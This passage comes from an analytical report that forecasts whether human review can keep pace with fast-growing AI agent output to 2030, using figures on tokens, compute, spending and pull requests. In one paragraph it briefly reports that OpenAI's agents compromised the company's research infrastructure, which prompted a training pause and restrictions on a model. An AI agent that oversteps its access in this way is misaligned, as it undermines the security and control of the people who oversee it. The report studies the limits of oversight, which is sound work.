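The same reasoning applies to the choice of what to count. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites data from coding-agent sessions showing that only 44% of the code agents produced survived into commits. Counting all generated lines would therefore overstate the code to review by a factor of 2.3. If the 44% share holds steady, the growth rate would still be right, and the error would shift the curve in the 12-month row by about 14 months. If the share falls over time, counting generated lines will also overstate the growth rate, and the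 error will grow every year.

Recording the load every month in the same unit is therefore more useful for a forecast to 2030 than settling which unit is right.

### If items get longer as well as more numerous

*Flow-by-Flow* writes the condition for proper review as $V \times L \le C$, where $V$ is the number of items, $L$ is their length and $C$ is capacity. When both $V$ and $L$ grow, their growth factors multiply. Suppose the yearly growth that Adams and colleagues report at Meta, 51% in changes per developer and 106% in lines per change, applied to the same changes and continued to 2030. Coverage would then depend heavily on how much longer it takes to review a longer change:

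| Review time per change | Growth in load per year | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 1.5 times | 66% | 19% |
| rises with the square root of length | 2.2 times | 46% | 4.5% |
| rises in proportion to length | 3.1 times | 32% | 1.1% |

(These calculations again start from full coverage with no slack, and review capacity stays flat for each developer.)

An organisation that counts only the number of changes would use the first line and could overestimate its 2030 coverage by a factor of 18. Changes probably can't double in length every year for four years, though, because a 60-line change would grow to nearly 1,100 lines. Teams are more likely to split such changes up, which would make each one easier to read but leave the total amount of code the same.

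Review may also take longer per line. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about code review, describes a common complaint that AI-written code comes with no explanation of why it was designed that way. Reviewers have to work out the intent before they can judge whether the code achieves it. A one-time 30% increase in the time each review takes would bring the 12-month curve forward by about four and a half months. The effect would be much larger if the code became harder to understand every year, but the complaints don't show that.

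### Is there enough computing power?

Token output can't keep doubling every four months unless someone builds the computers to run the models, or the models need less computing. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that in late 2025 the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second with one large open model. The figure depends on how much text the model has to read for each request. Capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year at a fixed model size. Demand at the time was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and seems to be growing about tenfold a year.

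If supply was five times as large as demand at the end of 2025, demand would catch up at those growth rates in about 18 months, in mid-2027. The limit would come sooner for coding agents, which often reread very long files. Epoch AI thinks the chips would already struggle to serve all the potential demand from programmers with the longest requests. It also calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models in use are.

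More recent data suggest faster growth in supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The newer measure, of agent capacity, also accounts for the chips' memory and the connections between them, which matter a lot for running agents. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity doubles about every five and a half months, almost exactly the doubling time of Google's API tokens.

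The last row of the scenario table requires an eightfold increase every year. With computing supply growing 3.4-fold to 4.6-fold a year, each token would have to take roughly half as much computing as the year before. Something like this has been happening. Exame's *O paradoxo dos tokens* (2026), which summarises a report by the consultancy Exponential View, says the average price of a million tokens fell from \$17 to \$2 in about two years. But part of that fall must come from the better chips that Epoch has already counted, so multiplying the two trends would exaggerate the possible growth.

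AI companies can also move computing from one use to another. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as use of its coding agent surged. Google has plenty of room to make a similar shift, since its internal developer tools used only about 3% of its tokens in May 2026. If its capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and these tools end up with a third of it by the end of 2030, their tokens could double about every four and a half months until then. A worldwide shortage of computing therefore doesn't prevent very fast growth in the output that people have to review.

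### Can the building boom last until 2030?

These growth rates are easier to defend for 2027 than for 2030. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* reports that Google's parent company had capital expenditure of \$51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. The company expects to spend about \$200 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. But its capital expenditure has exceeded the cash the business generates for two quarters in a row.

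If Alphabet kept doubling its spending every year, it would spend \$3.2 trillion in 2030. That is more than six times the "half-trillion dollar revenue run rate" that its chief executive recently announced, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Revenue is growing by about 25% a year, so spending growth will almost certainly have to slow well before then.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry as a whole because other companies still use most of the world's AI computing. Within a few years the two labs may use a much larger share, and then they can grow only about as fast as total production of AI computing. Industry capital spending is already approaching \$1 trillion a year, and Epoch thinks that making it grow even faster would take dramatic economic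 changes.

The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter is already growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of chips. Electrical power is growing at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. After four more years at that pace, the largest site would have 28 times the power of today's largest.

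People who expect fast growth to continue have good answers to some of this. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Evans calls the present shortage transitory, because at least a trillion dollars' worth of data centres is on the way and models are quickly becoming cheaper to run. Customers also seem eager to use whatever becomes available. Exame gives an elasticity of demand between 1.2 and 1.8, so a 10% price cut increases token use by 12% to 18% and total spending still rises.

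The same analyst points out that this year's crunch came from sudden demand in one use, software development. Other professions may adopt agents as programmers have, which would mean several more years of rapid growth, or they may have less use for them.

### Will customers pay for it?

Cost may limit agents before computing supply does. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's \$1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer who ran 100 agents for about \$13,000 each a month, or about \$3,000 each with cheaper settings. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman, dezvăluire din interiorul OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying that cost was never an issue for customers before but has suddenly become a huge one. He was also promoting a future in which agents work constantly without being asked, so he evidently thinks the problem is solvable.

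The fastest growth is inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than \$600 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay, and a tenth of researchers used more than \$7,000. Agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. Before June, the agents' total working time had been lower than the humans'.

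Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this spending was recently doubling about every month. At that rate, the median would reach \$2.5 million per researcher per day after a year, so the growth is clearly a burst of adoption and not a trend to extend to 2030.

Even a short burst of growth can overwhelm reviewers, though. Suppose a researcher needs one hour to check ten hours of agent work (an invented ratio). With 3.1 agent-days for each human day, checking takes about two and a half hours a day. After two more doublings it would take nearly ten, longer than the working day. At the recent pace, those doublings would have taken about two months.

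Finished work has usually grown much more slowly than spending. The Free Press Journal reports that, according to Google's chief executive, teams in three parts of the company used its latest model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. Google is promoting its own product, but even if the figures are right, the increase in code is much smaller than the fourfold growth in Google's API tokens over a year. If the 30% refers to errors per line of code, total errors fell by about 5%.

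Heilman and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, studied 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who opened about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. If a company's pull requests rose by that much once and then stayed level, coverage would fall from 100% to 71% and stay there. The 24-month row also reaches 71% after one year, so a forecaster with only one year of data couldn't tell a single jump from the start of a long decline. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gains kept growing, though they were barely present in older code.

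However, there is some evidence that commits, and not only tokens, can grow very quickly. Alderson, in *What next for the compute crunch*, cites a figure from GitHub's chief operating officer showing that commits rose at an annualised rate of about 14-fold over three months. At that rate they would double about every three months, faster than in the last row of the scenario table. But three months is a short period, and many of these commits are probably in personal projects that nobody would review anyway.

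### Would organisations produce less?

Organisations can also choose to produce less. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training that summer too. Both companies are in a close commercial race, so competition doesn't make a pause impossible.

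OpenAI also published data on where the computing went. On 7 August it placed further security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model. In the following week, computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Computing for other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall because those models already used much more. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%.

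A restriction on one model can therefore limit that model's output effectively while hardly changing the total volume. An organisation may want exactly this if Astra's work is what most needs checking. But it wouldn't help a team whose reviewers have too much to read overall, since researchers would use the computers for other work.

These pauses also came from security incidents, not from reviewers falling behind, and there is little evidence that organisations cut output for that reason. The company that He and colleagues studied and the OpenAI team that Lopopolo described both relaxed human review instead. A company with a strict review gate has less choice. *Beyond Code Generation* notes that requiring a person to read every line limits agents' output to what people can review. Similarly, in Chen and Stratton's simulation to 2031, output levels off unless review speeds up.

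*Flow-by-Flow* points out that when anyone may submit work, nothing ties the number of submissions to the number reviewers can check. A journal, for example, can charge fees, limit submissions per author or reject papers unread, but it can't pause the agents that write them.

A temporary cut in output only delays the fall in coverage unless growth slows as well. In the 12-month row, a two-week pause delays the fall by two weeks if output then resumes where it stopped. A team that switched off half its agents at the end of 2028 would raise its coverage from 25% to 50%. If output then kept doubling every year, coverage would be back at 25% by the end of 2029. To stay at 50%, the team would have to permanently limit its output to twice what its reviewers can check.

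### Which scenarios survive

The 24-month and 12-month rows pass all these tests. By the end of 2030, they imply four times and 16 times as much work for each unit of review capacity, respectively, whereas computing supply would grow more than a hundredfold if it kept its present rate. Computing supply wouldn't be the limit even if its growth slowed a great deal. Demand for the work could still limit the 12-month row. An engineer at Mergify, who opens 2.7 pull requests a day in 2026, would open 11 a day in the 24-month row and 43 in the 12-month row. Forty-three small changes a day is conceivable if agents do most of the maintenance on a large product, but many companies wouldn't have that much worth changing.

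The same engineer would open about 690 pull requests a day in the 6-month row and about 11,000 in the 4-month row. Tokens or agents' steps might grow that much, particularly at AI companies. But it is very hard to see how an ordinary software company would use so many finished changes, especially since Demirer and colleagues found that extra apps hadn't led people to use apps more. These rows are unlikely to describe finished work for the whole period, though they could describe a year or so in which a company adopts agents quickly.

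A company could lose three quarters of its review coverage in one year, even if output growth slows afterwards. Suppose output doubles every six months in 2027 and its growth rate then halves each year, with review capacity flat. Coverage falls to 25% by the end of 2027, 12.5% a year later and 8.8% the year after that. It reaches 7.4% at the end of 2030 and never drops below 6.25%. The slowdown prevents the fall to 0.4% in the scenario table, but coverage still ends up close to the 12-month row.
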